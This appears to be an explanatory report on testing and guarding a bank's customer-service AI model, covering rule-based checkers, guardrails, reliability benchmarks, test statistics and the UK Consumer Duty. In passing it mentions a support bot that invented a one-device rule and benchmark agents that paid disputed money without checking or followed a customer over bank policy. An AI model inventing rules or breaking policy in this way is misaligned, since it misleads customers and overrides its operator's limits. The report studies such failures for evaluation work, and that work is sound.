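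Checking actions is easier than checking sentences, because a request to a software tool has labelled fields. In December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which compares an AI agent's tool calls with approved rules and blocks any that break them (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Delta Air Lines and LoanLogics, a mortgage auditing company, plan to use it. In the savings example, such a system could stop the assistant from deducting £320, but not from telling the customer that the charge is £320. A language model drafts the rules, so mistakes in translating the policy into rules can remain. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents another system for checking tool calls, and describes its guarantees as depending on the formal specification and trusted inputs.

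### What the rules leave out

Even a perfect translation covers only the subjects the rules mention. Suppose the assistant writes, "There is no charge because of your diagnosis, and the money will arrive today." If the bank's policy has no variable for payment times, the product can prove the part about the charge but does not check when the money will arrive. It lists the unchecked text separately, so the bank's software has to check that list as well as the "Valid" result.

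The one-device rule that Cursor's support bot invented would probably have passed the check in the same way. Anyone writing the policy before the incident would have had no reason to include a variable for the number of devices, so the product would have reported that it could not translate the claim. Cursor could have blocked every answer that contained untranslated text, but that would also have stopped many harmless replies.

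Rules that depend on several events are harder still. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether models could detect when an agent had broken a policy. Most of their mistakes were missed breaches, often of rules with conditions or cumulative limits. For example, if the savings account allowed two free withdrawals a year, a checker given only today's conversation could not determine whether a withdrawal was the third.

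Terms such as "fair" are hard to translate for a different reason. The bank could create a true-or-false variable called `isFair`, but a language model would have to decide whether the answer was fair before the solver could use it, so the proof would add nothing to the model's opinion. AWS advises that automated reasoning is unsuitable for "subjective decisions that require human judgment". The bank can write rules for some parts of fairness, for example that every quotation must mention the waiver, but an answer could follow all of them and still pressure a frightened customer into a bad decision.

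### What Amazon's accuracy figures mean

AWS launched Automated Reasoning checks in August 2025 with a blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, that did not describe the test behind the 99% figure. In November, AWS promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

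An and colleagues' paper does describe a test. They took questions and answers about policy documents and made some of the answers wrong by removing a condition, reversing the conclusion or combining contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 sound answers and 186 others, and they ran each one three times, for 1,689 decisions. The product wrongly approved ten. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals:

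$$1 - \frac{10}{1{,}689} = 99.4\%$$

A checker that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they report that the product approved only 14.9% of sound answers. They prefer the measure because a firm that runs a chatbot wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is very different from detecting 99% of correct responses.

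The table compares the product with other methods on the same test.

| Method | Wrong answers approved | Sound answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three matching translations | 1.8% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 4.8% | 28.0% |
| Three language model judges, all approving | 5.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 8.8% | 55.0% |
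| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 21.1% | 86.3% |

With one translation, the product performed about as well as three judges that used no logic. Its low error rate therefore seems to depend heavily on requiring three translations to match. The solver's more distinctive contribution is the reason it gives for each verdict, since a list of rules and a counterexample are more useful to an auditor than a judge's rejection alone.

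The product might do better in practice, because nobody had corrected the rules used in this test. When staff spent several hours correcting the rules for Ryanair's policy, the share of sound answers the product approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and the number of wrong answers it approved fell from two out of 18 to none. Eighteen wrong answers are too few to establish a low error rate, because a checker that approved one wrong answer in ten would still reject all 18 about 15% of the time. Staff had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

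It might also do worse, because An and colleagues created the wrong answers mechanically and concede that real models may make different kinds of mistakes. All these figures come from the product's developer. The Stanford study used different software and tested only the translation of rules.

### Scripts and model-based checks in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, sits between the customer and the model and uses scripts instead of translating policies into logic. Developers write the scripts to set out how a conversation should proceed. The model summarises each message in a short phrase, which the software uses to find a matching script. The script determines the next step, and the model writes the reply. If no script matches, the model chooses the next step. The bank could use a script to make the assistant ask about illness before it discusses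 charges, but the model could still get the charge wrong.

To catch such mistakes, the toolkit can use a language model to check whether the source text supports the reply. This check was right 80% of the time in a test by Rebedea and colleagues, in which half the answers were unsupported. Checks for harmful content did better, blocking close to 99% of harmful requests and only 2% of helpful ones. The models in these tests date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* tells developers to treat its example prompts as a starting point and to evaluate them further before using them with customers.

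A good safety filter may still be poor at enforcing a bank's policy. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, models trained to detect unsafe content were mostly less than 60% accurate at detecting policy breaches. Another of NeMo's checks compares several of the model's answers to the same question to find disagreement, so it will miss the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer.

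Unlike logic rules, a model can check whether a reply is rude or confusing without the firm having to define either word. But the model's verdict is also probabilistic and has its own failure rate.

### Missed errors, needless refusals and handover to staff

Every checker lets some false answers through and blocks some sound ones. Suppose the bank's assistant writes one million answers a year and 2% of them misstate the bank's policy. A checker catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 3% of the sound answers. The results are

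$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1{,}000 \text{ false answers that reach customers}$$

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.98 \times 0.03 = 29{,}400 \text{ needless refusals}$$

The share of false answers among those customers see falls from 2% to about 0.1%. But 61% of the 48,400 answers the checker blocks are sound, because sound answers were so much more common than false ones to begin with.

At the rates in An and colleagues' main test, the checker would be much stricter. It would let through only about 360 false answers but decline to approve about 834,000 sound ones. Even at the approval rate from the corrected Ryanair policy, it would decline to approve more than half of the sound answers.

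An and colleagues reply that these are deferrals, not failures, because the assistant can revise its answer or pass the customer to staff. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers the product labelled Valid from 9% to 46%. Revision is also risky, because the checker might mistakenly approve any new version of a wrong answer. An and colleagues tested this with 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents. After up to ten rounds of revision, their product had approved answers to one of them, while three of the four other checkers had approved answers to all 14.

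According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the firm's own software must decide what to do with each result. The product does not block any answers itself. For the savings assistant, the bank might send a Valid answer, add the missing condition to a Satisfiable one, and ask the model once to rewrite an Invalid one. If the rewrite fails, or if the translations disagree, a member of staff could take over.

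Sending blocked answers to staff soon becomes expensive. If staff spent ten minutes on each of the 48,400 blocked answers in the example, the bank would need about 8,000 hours of their time a year, or roughly five full-time employees. If it does not hire them, customers will wait and some will give up. A customer who needs the money urgently may take out a loan instead.

The refusals may also fall mostly on the people who most need help. "What is the early withdrawal charge?" is easy to translate into logic, but a message from someone who has just received a diagnosis and is worried about their family may be harder, so the checker is more likely to label the conversation ambiguous. If one customer in 500 is terminally ill, blocking half of the answers to them would add only 1,000 refusals in a million answers, so the bank would have to measure refusals for that group separately. The product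 also supports only US English, according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, so the bank would need another arrangement for customers who write in other languages.

A good handover can reduce the harm. The assistant should pass the conversation to staff so that the customer does not have to explain their illness again, and tell the customer how long they will wait. If no staff are available, it can still give them the bank's approved text about the charge and the waiver, because an apology alone would tell them less than a printed leaflet.

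Customers have to wait even when the answer passes, because the product can't start checking until the answer is complete, and then takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. A smaller translation model would be faster but probably less accurate. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model specifically for this kind of work, and its first attempt was right only 44% of the time on a logic benchmark.

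### Whether strict rules defeat the purpose

If the bank can write its policy as exact rules, it may not seem to need a language model. A list of approved replies cannot answer questions nobody anticipated, and a checker may block the model's answers to them because they fall outside its rules. The bank could end up paying more for a system that works like the old scripted chatbot, with a longer queue for its staff.

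Defenders of rule layers can answer that the rules need to cover only a small part of the conversation. Customers don't benefit from variation in how the withdrawal charge is calculated, so code can determine it. The model can still do what it is most useful for, which is understanding the message about the hospital, asking a tactful question and explaining the result. The bank can also apply stricter rules where the stakes are higher, using approved text for the waiver and a looser check for an explanation of how interest works. This gives firms another reason to test systems that combine models with formal rules.

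That reply is persuasive for the savings account, where the rule depends on a single fact from the conversation. It is weaker for a product such as travel insurance, where cover may depend on dozens of facts and on words such as "reasonable". The model then has to interpret much more before the code runs, and an error in one fact can produce the wrong decision even if the code is correct. The bank or insurer can only find out how often this happens by testing whole conversations, including ones in which the customer is vague, upset or mistaken.

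## Repeated testing of customer-service agents

Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents, released a benchmark in June 2024, τ-bench, that tests agents over whole conversations. An agent is a language model that can use software tools as well as write replies. The benchmark simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions the agent cannot see. The agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. When the conversation ends, ordinary code compares the database with the one a correct agent would have left. If the customer asked for a refund that the policy forbids, the database should show no refund.

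### Succeeding on every attempt

The benchmark's measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of *k* separate attempts. Unlike the exact-match scores in the IBM study, it ignores differences in wording. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

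The numerator is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts that all succeeded, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any *k* attempts. For a task with six successes in eight attempts, pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising the success rate to the power of *k* overestimates pass^k on average, and in this example it would give 32%. The benchmark then averages the pass^k values over all tasks.

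Programmers more often use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. That suits someone who can run several versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a bank's customer has one conversation and usually cannot tell whether the answer was right.

An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass^k. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts. If every task is equally hard, it will complete a task eight times in a row only 43% of the time. If instead it never fails on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, the figure is 58%:

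$$0.9^8 = 0.43 \qquad 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8^8 = 0.58$$

Both agents would fail one customer in ten if customers brought all the tasks equally often. But the second agent's failures all come from half the tasks, so a bank could send those tasks to staff and let the agent handle the rest.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 for the shop tasks, the average chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If all the shop tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some of them reliably and others badly.

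### From shops and airlines to banking

Some of the early failures were caused by errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an audit had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* describes a later version that corrects tasks in all the older settings, partly using fixes from Amazon and Anthropic. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of the airline, shop and telecoms tasks on a single attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

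*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder domain, with 97 tasks at an invented bank that has 698 documents about its products and procedures. A task requires 18.6 of these documents and 9.5 tool calls on average, and the agent has to find some of the tools by reading about them in the documents. GPT-5.2 achieved both the best single-attempt score, 25.5%, and the best pass^4, 13.4%, but with different search methods. Giving agents exactly the documents they needed raised the best scores only to 39.7% and 26.8%, so searching was not the only difficulty.

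Several of the failures would worry a real bank. In one task, a customer whose disputed transactions were still under review claimed that the bank had approved them all and asked for the money. Many agents paid without checking. In another, a customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejected increases while a dispute was open, so the agent had to handle the increase first, but many agents followed the customer's order instead.

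Scores have since improved. Sierra later measured GPT-5.5 at 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% for pass^4. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a live leaderboard, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. The leaderboard doesn't include pass^k, so it doesn't show whether these models are also more dependable. The newest benchmark in the family, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), tests whether AI can build a customer-service agent, and 35 of its 53 tasks are in banking.

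A bank's assistant may be less reliable on the telephone than in text. Sierra found that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clear audio and 26% to 38% with background noise, interruptions and poor connections, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before answering. When a voice agent misheard a name or email address, it could not confirm the caller's identity and the rest of the conversation failed.

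The savings question is much easier than these banking tasks, since it needs only one page of policy and a couple of look-ups. A score of 51% on the benchmark therefore does not mean the savings assistant would misinform half its customers. In addition, Shi and colleagues mark only the final state of the database, so an assistant that quoted £320 without changing any records could still pass. The bank would have to check the quoted figure as well.

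### Easy questions and small changes of wording

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest score is the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each question in a family four times.

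| Model | One answer right | Four answers to one question all right | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the strictest measure, which requires all 16 tries at a question to be right. Part of the drop is expected, because more tries give a model more chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been independent and spread evenly across the questions, it would have got all 16 right only 70% of the time. It did better because it made most of its mistakes on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always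 failed, and the rest came from questions it sometimes failed.

The exam overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but a savings assistant mostly reads text. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, working alone, without a calculator and with only one try.

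But some of the mistakes on text would matter to the bank. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a detail that had changed, and solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. The savings assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it gave the usual charge to a customer whose message mentioned bad news from the hospital.

Testing several wordings helps to find such faults. Among the best 12 models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. A tester who tried just one question from each family would have missed many of these failures.

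Rewording also affects agents on τ-bench. In Princeton's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, paraphrasing the instructions reduced one agent's accuracy by 16%, from 59.2% to about 50%, and another's by only 2%. The first agent lost no accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Agents with similar accuracy can also differ in how consistently they reach the same outcome across runs. In Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, two agents with accuracies of 83.1% and 80.8% scored 0.77 and 0.65 for this consistency.

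These results come from Rabanser and colleagues, who ran each task five times on models released over about two years. Overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The team recommends that firms set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent deals with the public, and higher ones for agents that act without supervision. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable when its replies go straight to customers.

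### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose the savings assistant passes every conversation in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test does not rule out with 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

An assistant that fails in more than 0.1% of conversations would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 test conversations without a failure. But an assistant with a failure rate just below 0.1% would still misinform almost 1,000 customers in a million.

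| Independent conversations, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million customers at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 97, the number of banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 375, the number of tasks in τ³-bench according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If the assistant fails once in 3,000 conversations, the limit rises to about 0.16%. To restore the lower limit after fixing that fault, the bank must test the assistant on new conversations, because it has adjusted the assistant to pass the original 3,000.

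The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of what customers will ask, but simulated conversations may not be. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers do not capture differences in expertise, colloquial language, or ambiguous or ungrammatical messages. A bank could start from questions that customers have already asked its staff.

Even a representative sample may include too few people from a small group to show how often the assistant fails them. If one customer in 500 is terminally ill, a random sample of 3,000 will include about six of them. If the assistant answers all six correctly, the bank can rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence. The assistant could pass the test while misinforming a third of the people the waiver is for. To show with the same confidence that it fails fewer than one in 1,000 of them, the bank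 would need about 3,000 separate conversations with terminally ill customers, with no failures.

### Why repeated runs count for less

A bank that finds it hard to collect 3,000 questions might write 100 and run each 30 times. These runs are not independent, because a question that the assistant answers correctly once is more likely to succeed again. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. If *n* is the total number of runs, *m* the number per question and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same question, the equivalent number of independent runs is

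$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} = \frac{3{,}000}{1 + 29 \times 0.5} \approx 194$$

with a correlation of 0.5. A test without failures would then support a limit of about 1.5%, or 15,000 customers in a million. Running each question thousands of times would hardly help, since 100 questions with this correlation can never be worth more than 200 independent runs.

This limit is approximate because the correction was designed for averages. Under the beta-binomial model, a common way to describe how failure rates differ between questions, the same test gives a limit of about 0.75%. That is half as high, but still more than seven times the 0.1% the bank might have reported.

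A correlation of 0.5 is not especially pessimistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a programming benchmark. *GYROval* (2026) tested cultural values by running 225 scenarios 30 times each at temperature zero, for a total of 6,750 runs. Counting those runs as independent would have made the margins of error about 5.5 times too small. That is almost exactly the square root of 30, the factor expected if every repeat gave the same result, so the repeats added practically no information. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which studied flattery by Google's models, measured a much lower correlation of 0.17. Even so, its 8,830 responses carried only as much information as about 1,716 independent ones.

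The bank cannot estimate the correlation from a test in which nothing fails, because every run has the same result. A small trial beforehand may not help much, since *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely. A cautious bank would count each question once, regardless of the number of runs, and its 100 questions would then support a limit of 3%.

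Results on different questions can be correlated too, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found in several widely used tests. If the bank has a language model write 3,000 questions from ten templates, many will be near copies, and the assistant will tend to pass or fail them together. Slightly varied questions may still add more information than exact repeats. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the correlation between questions in the same family was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the best 12 models.

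Testers should state what they counted when they report results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a published test in which four of 328 prompts produced a failure, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that fail. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many responses failed, so a reader could not work out how often a user would receive a bad response.

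Repeating questions is still useful for finding intermittent failures, and it is necessary for calculating pass^k. With a fixed budget, the bank could ask most questions once, to estimate the failure rate, and repeat a smaller selection to see how much the answers vary.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that an affordable test will probably miss them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, describes a way to predict them from smaller tests. The method estimates the probability that each question will cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did, because a question that has never produced a wrong answer might still do so once in 10,000 tries. Researchers can then use the riskiest questions in a test to estimate how likely the riskiest questions in a much larger group are to cause failures.

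Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability exceeded by only one question in *n*. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest questions in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose the bank tests 1,000 questions about withdrawals and finds that one in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the false £320 charge, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. The values of −ln *Q* are 9.21 and 6.91, so the factor is 6.91/9.21, or 0.75. Extending the pattern gives the following forecast.

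| Number of questions | −ln *Q* | Failure probability of the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Among a million customers, the bank should therefore expect someone to ask a question for which the agent states the wrong charge about one time in 20, although no question in the test produced errors nearly that often.

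Jones and colleagues mostly forecast whether models would give instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin for a bank deciding whether to launch an assistant, but the bank could still use the forecasts to decide which kinds of answer to fix first. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many questions as the test, and nobody knows how accurate forecasts would be far beyond that ratio.

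The method also requires the test questions to resemble real ones, so it would not cover a new kind of question that customers start asking after a change in the law. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single question. Calculating it from the model's token probabilities takes much less computation, but requires access to those probabilities and works best when the failure is a particular piece of text.

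Another approach, importance sampling, deliberately uses a model that fails more often. The tester counts its failures and gives each one less weight, according to how much likelier the altered model was to write that answer. For example, if an altered assistant states the wrong charge in 25 of 500 answers, and each of those answers is 500 times as likely as from the original, the estimate for the original is

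$$\frac{25}{500} \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.0001$$

or one in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original assistant would probably have contained no failures at all. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, using versions of a model altered to be unsafe.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom makes the kinds of mistake the original makes. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a few samples may then have enormous weights and dominate the result. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the second model by repeatedly concentrating on half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. They choose these answers using the model's internal signals, which a bank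 renting a hosted model usually cannot see. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing methods can give estimates of zero for the rarest events. A bank should not take such an estimate as proof of safety.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction lets a system keep more than one possible answer when it is uncertain. Suppose the savings assistant has to decide whether a customer loses 90 days' interest or nothing. The bank collects 999 past questions with known answers and has the model score how implausible each correct answer is. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 990th as a threshold. For a new customer, the system keeps every possible answer that scores at or below the threshold. If only one remains, the assistant gives it. Otherwise, it asks a question or passes the customer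 to staff.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, the answers it keeps will include the right one at least 99% of the time, however poor the model is. A poor model keeps both answers more often. The guarantee holds because the score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

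The proof requires the test cases and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. This condition fails if the bank launches a new account, a rise in interest rates brings in customers with different questions, or the supplier changes the model that produces the scores. The bank would then have to collect new cases and calculate a new threshold.

The 99% is also an average over all customers and all sets of test cases. Terminally ill customers are only 0.2% of the total, so the system could exclude the right answer for every one of them and still meet the 99%. The share of right answers among those the assistant gives can also be lower than 99%. If the system keeps both possibilities for half the customers, it can't have excluded the right one for them, so all its errors fall on the other half, and as many as 2% of those customers could get a wrong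 answer. Conformal methods can help a bank decide when to involve staff, but the bank still needs to measure what customers are told.

### Mistakes by model graders

Testers often use a language model to grade long conversations, because human graders are slow and expensive. When failures are rare, the model's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the savings assistant states a false charge in 10 of 10,000 test conversations. A grader that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the sound conversations will report about 59 failures, nearly six times the true number.

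Staff can read the 59 flagged conversations and discard the 50 mistakes. To find the failure that the grader missed, they would also have to read some of the conversations it passed. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 passes support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The bank can make this correction only if it knows what share of failures the grader catches.

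Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark *Humanity's First Exam* and Claude Fable 5.2 to check the answers marked wrong. Claude judged that about 3% of those answers might have been right. Kelly and colleagues did not report a similar check of the answers marked right, so it is less certain how many of those were wrong.

Asking the same grader repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an answer by the same model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Using different models is better but still falls well short of independent grading. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. The judges shared so many mistakes that together they gave only as much information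 as about two independent judges.

Simulated customers can also make mistakes. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations from their banking test. In four of them, about 2%, the simulated customer made a mistake that could have caused a correct agent to fail, such as inventing identity details. This error rate hardly matters when agents fail most tasks, but it would make it impossible to measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

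The bank can avoid some of these problems by checking replies with code wherever the right answer is known. A program can extract the charge from a reply and compare it with £78.90, or check that the reply includes the bank's standard sentence about the waiver. The grader then has to judge only what code cannot, such as whether the explanation contradicts the figure. Staff can check a random sample of the grader's decisions.

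### When to test again

A bank's test results apply to the system it tested, which the supplier can later change. Kelly and colleagues planned their questions partly around Gemini 3.5 Flash, but before they ran the final test, Google withdrew that model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A change of settings can matter as much as a new model. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the model's strictest score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Gemini 4 Neon's overall score barely changed after the same reduction. The bank therefore cannot assume that a cheaper setting is safe on one model because it was safe on another.

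The company that serves the model can also affect the results. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* compares suppliers running the same models on the airline tasks, with the policy, simulated customer and grading unchanged. OpenRouter chose these tasks because models already do well on them, which makes a poor supplier easier to spot. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best score, at 80.0%.

The bank should repeat its tests whenever it or a supplier changes the model, the reasoning setting, the instructions, the search system or the servers. It should also repeat them when its charges or policies change, since an assistant that correctly described last year's waiver may make mistakes about the current one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing at intervals even without a known change, because the data and software around an agent can drift from the original test conditions.

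Running the old and new versions on the same questions before switching makes the comparison more precise, and staff can read every conversation that only one version failed. But a retest of ordinary size will detect only large changes. If an update doubles the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of failures in 3,000 independent conversations rises from three to six. The worse version would have three or fewer failures about 15% of the time.

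To detect smaller changes, the bank has to keep checking real conversations after the launch. In a random sample of 30,000 conversations, the same doubling would raise the expected number of failures from 30 to 60, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. At two minutes per conversation, checking the sample would take staff about 1,000 hours. A grader could reduce the work, provided staff regularly checked the conversations it passed as well as those it flagged.

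## The UK Consumer Duty and the regulator's published examples

If the bank finds that its savings assistant misstates the withdrawal charge in one conversation in 1,000, it has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to stay on its website. In the UK, the main test is the FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale and does not specify an acceptable failure rate.

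### What the Duty requires

The Duty starts from Principle 12 of the FCA Handbook, under which a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three cross-cutting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. Good faith means honesty and fair, open dealing, according to Buzzacott's *The FCA's approach to AI*. More detailed rules cover four outcomes.

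| Outcome | What the firm must do | How the savings assistant could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design products for the needs of a particular group of customers | It steers people who may soon need their money towards a fixed term |
| Price and value | Make sure the price is reasonable for what customers get | It leads customers to pay charges the bank should have waived |
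| Consumer understanding | Communicate so that customers can make timely, informed decisions | It describes the waiver in words few people can follow |
| Consumer support | Help customers use the product without unreasonable barriers | It refuses to answer and leaves them in a long queue |

When a firm deals with a customer one to one, the Handbook requires it, where appropriate, to tailor its communication to that person and check that they have understood important information. An accurate answer may therefore not be enough. "Clause 7.3 disapplies the interest adjustment on certification" might describe the waiver correctly, but few people who had just received a diagnosis would realise from it that they owed nothing.

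The support outcome also limits how far the bank can protect itself by refusing to answer. A strict checker that sent half of all sound answers to an understaffed team would reduce false statements, but the delays could breach the Duty.

Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get, find out whether any group does worse than others, and act if one does. At least once a year, the board must approve an assessment of whether customers are getting good outcomes. Monitoring outcomes can expose mistakes that reviewers miss when they read conversations. Suppose that before a bank introduced its assistant, 40 in every 10,000 people who withdrew early received the waiver, and that afterwards only 10 did. The assistant would probably be failing to mention the waiver, even if nobody had found a false answer.

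Under the Handbook, a firm must meet the standard that could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm that offers the same kind of product and takes account of its customers' needs. The FCA accepts in its guidance that some customers will still have poor outcomes. A single wrong answer can therefore break the law on misleading consumers without breaching the Duty. Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the FCA can investigate and fine the firm.

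### A small failure rate that the bank knows about

*FCA Board Focuses on AI*, by Davis, Maclean and colleagues, reports that when the Duty was new, the FCA's board asked how one could "foresee harm" where AI was involved. A measured failure rate answers part of that question. If the savings assistant misstates the charge once in 1,000 conversations, the bank can foresee about 1,000 misstatements in a million conversations, although it cannot predict which customers will receive them. Once the bank has measured the rate, it can no longer argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Avoiding the measurement would not help, because the test is what a prudent firm would have foreseen.

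Whether the rate is acceptable probably depends on what else the bank could have done. Suppose the bank compares three ways of answering a million questions a year.

| Who states the charge | Wrong charges per 1,000 answers | Customers given a wrong charge each year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, over the telephone | 5 | 5,000 |
| The model, in its own words | 1 | 1,000 |
| Code, using facts the model has gathered | 0.1 | 100 |

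The bank could use the first two rows to argue that its assistant is safer than its staff. But the third row shows that ordinary code would have prevented 900 of the model's 1,000 mistakes. A bank that knew this and still let the model state the charge would struggle to show that it had been prudent. It could better defend the remaining 100, particularly if it was still investigating their cause.

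The size of each mistake matters too, since a thousand quotations of £320 would do far more harm than a thousand of £80.

The bank will need evidence for these arguments. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), the Duty means firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm, and record their tests and how they fixed any problems. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA, in a review that was not about AI, listed "weak evidence of testing" among the areas for improvement and said that smaller firms' testing could be proportionate to their size. A small building society might therefore test fewer conversations than a national bank, but it would still have to explain why it considered that number enough.

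If a firm learns that its conduct has caused customers foreseeable harm, it must take appropriate action, which may include paying compensation, so correcting the assistant is only part of the bank's responsibility. If staff read a random sample of 30,000 conversations out of a million and find 30 misstated charges, the unread conversations probably contain about 970 more. A program could compare every charge in the stored conversations with the correct figure, and the bank could then contact the customers affected.

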